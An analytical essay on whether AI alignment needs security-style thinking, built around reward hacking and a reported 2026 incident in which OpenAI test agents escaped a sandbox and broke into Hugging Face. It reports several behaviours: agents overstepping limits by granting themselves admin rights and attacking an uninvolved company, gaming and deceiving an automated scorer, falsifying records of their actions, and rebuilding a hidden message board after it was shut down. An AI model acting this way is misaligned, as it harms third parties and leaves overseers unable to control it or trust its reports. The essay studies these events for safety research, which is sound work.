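Many people who worry about AI fear instead that a model's own aims could go wrong in training, so that it does harm without anyone attacking it. A sceptic can fairly ask who would then be choosing to exploit the flaw. If nobody is, the flaw resembles a memory error caused by a cosmic ray, and we can learn little about it from the history of Rowhammer.

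### The case against treating alignment as security

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intend. In 2023, researchers who were optimistic about alignment argued that the field should not adopt the way of thinking used in computer security.

Their main reason is that training is not an adversary. Attackers study a new defence and work around it, so a defence that stops 99% of new attacks today may soon stop almost none. But if a training method gives a model good values 99 times out of 100, using it doesn't make it less effective the next time, because gradient descent has no aim of defeating the researchers and doesn't adapt to their methods. Researchers could also train several models and have them check each other, which might bring the rate closer to 100%.

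The optimists accept that users attack models after release, but they say that in ordinary conversations ChatGPT doesn't steer towards inputs that would make it break its own rules. A mind can have good values without withstanding every possible input. Pain, hunger or exhaustion can make a decent person behave badly, and we don't conclude that the person had no morals. It would be more worrying if the person went looking for such conditions.

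A badly trained model might become a real adversary, and both sides agree that security thinking would then apply. The optimists argue that this possibility doesn't make today's work adversarial, because a hostile model that doesn't exist yet can't interfere with the training meant to prevent it. They think raising children is a better guide to training models than security is.

### What counts as a break

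Security researchers can usually tell when they have broken something, so they can demand a proof of concept. Seaborn and Dullien's program, for example, either ran code with administrator rights or it didn't. The optimists point out that alignment researchers seldom get such a clear signal, because people often disagree about what a published argument or experiment means.

In 2001, for example, Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and rewarding more powerful machines for producing that happiness. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine would cover the universe in molecular smiley faces. His objection is a break only if a powerful learner ends up pursuing whatever its reward measures. The optimists think that rewards shape a system's habits without necessarily making it want the reward itself, and nobody can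 build Hibbard's machine to find out who is right.

An experiment may not settle such a dispute either. Some researchers suspect that training can give rise to self-reinforcing patterns that take over the search for a good model and redirect it. Somebody built a small example in which training adjusted 16 numbers, and such a pattern appeared. About two and a half years later, somebody else raised the number to 1,000 and got very different results, which weakly suggested that larger systems are less prone to the problem. Modern models have billions of such numbers, so neither result is much evidence about them.

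The optimists are right that the signal is missing, but this gives them no reason for confidence. Nobody can say that a training method has survived an attempt to break it without knowing what would count as breaking it.

### Search without an enemy

The optimists' critics mostly grant that training is not an adversary, but reply that the comparison doesn't need one. Parents lock kitchen cupboards because a toddler will try every door, even without meaning any harm. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics without intending to. Chance produces variants, the drug kills most of them, and the survivors multiply.

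Training can work in a similar way. Developers often improve a model through reinforcement learning, which means they score its attempts at tasks and make the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reward hacking occurs when a system finds an unintended way to earn its reward without doing the task the reward was meant to measure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the well-known example of a boat-racing agent that learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course.

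Arbital describes a purer case. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for a general intelligence, which no computer could run, takes whatever actions bring it the most reward. The reward reaches it as a signal through a sensor. Hutter imagined that AIXI's makers would control the signal and use it to train the machine. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing the signal from them. Arbital does not count this as a malfunction, because AIXI would be doing what it was designed to do.

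The formula for repeated tries applies here too, with training in the attacker's place. Suppose a grader mistakenly gives full marks to one strategy in 1,000. One try has a 0.1% chance of hitting such a mistake. After 1,000 independent tries the chance is 63%, and training then makes the mistaken strategy more likely. A grader that is right 99.9% of the time can therefore produce a model that cheats far more often than one time in 1,000. The optimists' 99% refers to finished models, and accurate grading isn't enough to reach it if training finds and amplifies the grader's mistakes.

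The difficulty grows when a model has information its grader lacks. Suppose developers reward a model for good code and penalize it for security holes. If it writes a program with a hole they can't detect and they give it the highest mark, they have trained it to write such holes, although nobody intended that.

On this view, if developers wrongly assume that their training can't produce a certain behaviour, a more capable learner is more likely to expose the mistake. If the assumption is true, the extra capability does no harm. A false assumption can also be disastrous in the design of a nuclear reactor, which learns nothing, but a reactor doesn't go through thousands of variations and keep the ones that exploit the designer's mistake.

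The optimists answer that models have become better at picking up what people mean. A model that has already learned from a vast amount of text is less likely to learn an accidental shortcut from a small set of examples. They also say developers should avoid rewarding bad behaviour, which they admit is hard. A critic asked whether this second proposal was simply to use the true reward function.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Arbital's entry that it treated two problems as one. Developers may optimize a system for X and regret getting X, as with AIXI. Or they may optimize for X and get a system that pursues some other goal, Y, which correlated with X during training. Christiano thought the entry had not shown that the second problem resembles defence against an enemy. The reply was that an advanced system pursuing Y might pretend to pursue X, so fixing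 every known difference between X and Y would prove little. Christiano also raised the question of effort, guessing that early cryptographers did well to look for a workable scheme before worrying about every conceivable attack.

His distinction affects how to interpret evidence. A system that games its score is an example of the first problem, and it shows that search can find loopholes without any hostility. Evidence for the second problem would have to show that the system keeps a goal when the score is no longer at stake.

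### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. According to its technical report, published in August, OpenAI ran the agents in a sandbox meant to keep them off the internet, with some of its usual safeguards switched off so that it could measure their full ability. The agents got out of the sandbox and broke into OpenAI's research systems, then into parts of the live service of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and datasets and had no part in the test. There they reached internal data and downloaded four private collections of code.

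The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from their text. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

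Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. In the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved.

No person picked Hugging Face as a target or told the agents to attack it. The agents looked for flaws, found some that were previously unknown, and combined them into an attack. They also shared discoveries, so hundreds of agents could start from what one had found. Models did the searching and selecting that Seaborn and Dullien did in the Rowhammer case, so the comparison doesn't need a human attacker.

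The setting limits how far this result generalizes. Each task in the test, ExploitGym, told an agent to attack a particular piece of software, so the agent was supposed to look for vulnerabilities, but nobody had assigned the target in this incident. A model that OpenAI had asked to plan a holiday might never have started looking, and we can't estimate from this incident how often one would.

### What the agents were trying to do

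An ExploitGym task ends when the agent retrieves a hidden string called a flag. Some of the tasks may have no solution. Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents worked out how to produce correct flags without doing the tasks. But they believed, from reading about the test, that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Much of what they did next was an attempt to get around this check.

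METR's team had an AI model read the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and list the reasons each agent gave. An agent could give more than one.

| Reason for joining | Agents (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting credentials or infrastructure to share | 66 |
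| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Taking on work that another agent had assigned | 25 |
| Getting the software under test reset | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

For about 60% of the agents, the main reason was to understand or reach the scorer. For about 30%, it was to find solutions or other agents' attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol assigned these labels, and the investigators had no time to check them closely. The model had also taken part in the incident, and METR acknowledges that it would have been hard to tell if the model's analysis was misleading.

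OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions, and the two reports can both be right about part of the motive. They agree that the agents were reward hacking, meaning that they were trying to get a passing score by a route the test's designers had not intended. The attempt also failed, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its flag. OpenAI says that the agents' scores did not improve.

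METR found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and it found none that concluded the attack was allowed. One agent carried on after reasoning: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Very few agents even considered telling a human, and none did. METR's evidence counts against a suggestion in Fortune (2026), published before these reports came out, that the models may not even have considered their work cheating. Fortune also quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That may be a fair description of how the agents behaved.

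### Where the behaviour came from

METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, so the only account is OpenAI's. The company reviewed records of the training runs behind its research model and found that cheating had become more common as training went on. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test set-up, obtained the original and submitted a copy. The grader gave it a good mark, so training made that kind of behaviour more likely.

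Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but its tools couldn't set the time. It gave itself administrator rights on the machine, used them to change the time, and also earned a reward.

Optimists can claim these examples, because there was no hidden enemy and the models learned to do what OpenAI had mistakenly rewarded. But OpenAI was trying not to reward cheating. It says it had patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it observed, and it found these examples only by searching the records after the break-in. Developers can follow the advice to avoid rewarding bad behaviour only if they can see the behaviour. Some of the cheating exploited flaws in the test that its designers hadn't noticed, and a grader can't mark an agent down for using a flaw it doesn't detect.

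Here the security habit of looking for loopholes in one's own design would have been useful well before any hostile model existed. That supports the critics on reward hacking, the first of Christiano's two problems, but it doesn't show that every part of alignment needs the same approach.

### Stable hostile aims

A model with a stable hostile aim would have a goal opposed to its developers' wishes, keep that goal across settings, and act on it when it could. Such a model would be a full adversary. The break-in is weak evidence that one exists.

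The agents' goals were too changeable to fit easily with a settled plan against people. Some gave up their own tasks to help the group, and a few deliberately risked ending their own runs so that others could learn from the result. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because the next step looked unauthorized, then went ahead after another agent told it to go and set a six-minute deadline. Other agents refused to join. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first complied.

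At least 20% of the agents in METR's sample showed interest in altering records of their actions, and about 7% falsified some of those records, in what looked like small tests. The reasoning METR found was almost always about fooling the automated scorer or getting past security software, and only rarely and weakly about fooling humans. This is somewhat reassuring about the agents' motives but less so about their abilities, since a technique that misleads an automated reader of the records could mislead a human too.

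METR's agreement with OpenAI also excluded the questions most relevant to stable aims, so the investigators did not study whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They relied mostly on what the agents wrote while reasoning, which may not be a complete record of why the agents acted. The lack of evidence for stable aims in this case therefore doesn't show that these models have none.

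The optimists' complaint about unclear breaks holds up rather well here. Nobody disputes that the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it is much less clear what the break-in shows about what the models would do next, and people still disagree about what it means for alignment. OpenAI describes a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, but also calls the incident a warning shot. One outside investigator, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, thinks it was a major warning shot and might be the last one.

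### The three conditions with a model as the attacker

Most reward hacking crosses no trust boundary. The boat and the program that beat KataGo both stayed inside their games. The agent that copied the hidden software did get around a restriction, but the restriction, the software and the agent all belonged to one company's training exercise. Hugging Face was a separate party that had not agreed to any test, and the agents entered its systems without permission. They crossed a trust boundary in the same sense as Rowhammer did, and their aim of getting a good score makes no difference to Hugging Face.

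The condition of a privileged target is harder to apply. Hugging Face held private data and the means of reaching more of it, so a sensible thief would have had reasons to break in. But the agents mostly hoped to learn about the scorer, and METR's account gives no sign that they found anything there that helped them trick it. Someone assessing Hugging Face beforehand might well have concluded that an ExploitGym agent had nothing to gain from it. A mistaken belief can still motivate a break-in, so when the attacker is a model, the threat model has to cover whatever the attacker might believe is valuable, even if it is wrong.

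The behaviour could be reproducible without any single agent behaving the same way twice, because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and a discovery by one could serve the rest. The behaviour also had a recognizable trigger. Across many attempts, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet this group made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. On average, each unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as each of the others. Agents that did more reasoning on a task were also more likely to join the message board.

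The behaviour also survived an attempt to stop it. Agents had been leaving each other messages in training since May. On 5 July OpenAI responded to an outage by shutting down the service they were using, and its repairs wiped the message board. By 8 July agents had found another way to communicate and built a new board. OpenAI notes that the agents involved came from a model whose training had overlapped with the earlier period, so they may have learned the behaviour then. Closing one route left the learned tendency in the agents' weights, just as a weak memory cell flips again because its physical defect is still there.

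The trigger does depend on the surroundings. When OpenAI later gave its models the instructions and software that its customers' versions use, their tendency to attack systems outside the task fell, in some tests, by more than a factor of 100. These are the company's own early experiments on one kind of behaviour, but a drop that large would matter even if it were overstated. However, if each agent is 100 times less likely to misbehave and a company runs 100 times as many on similarly hopeless tasks, the expected number of incidents is the same.
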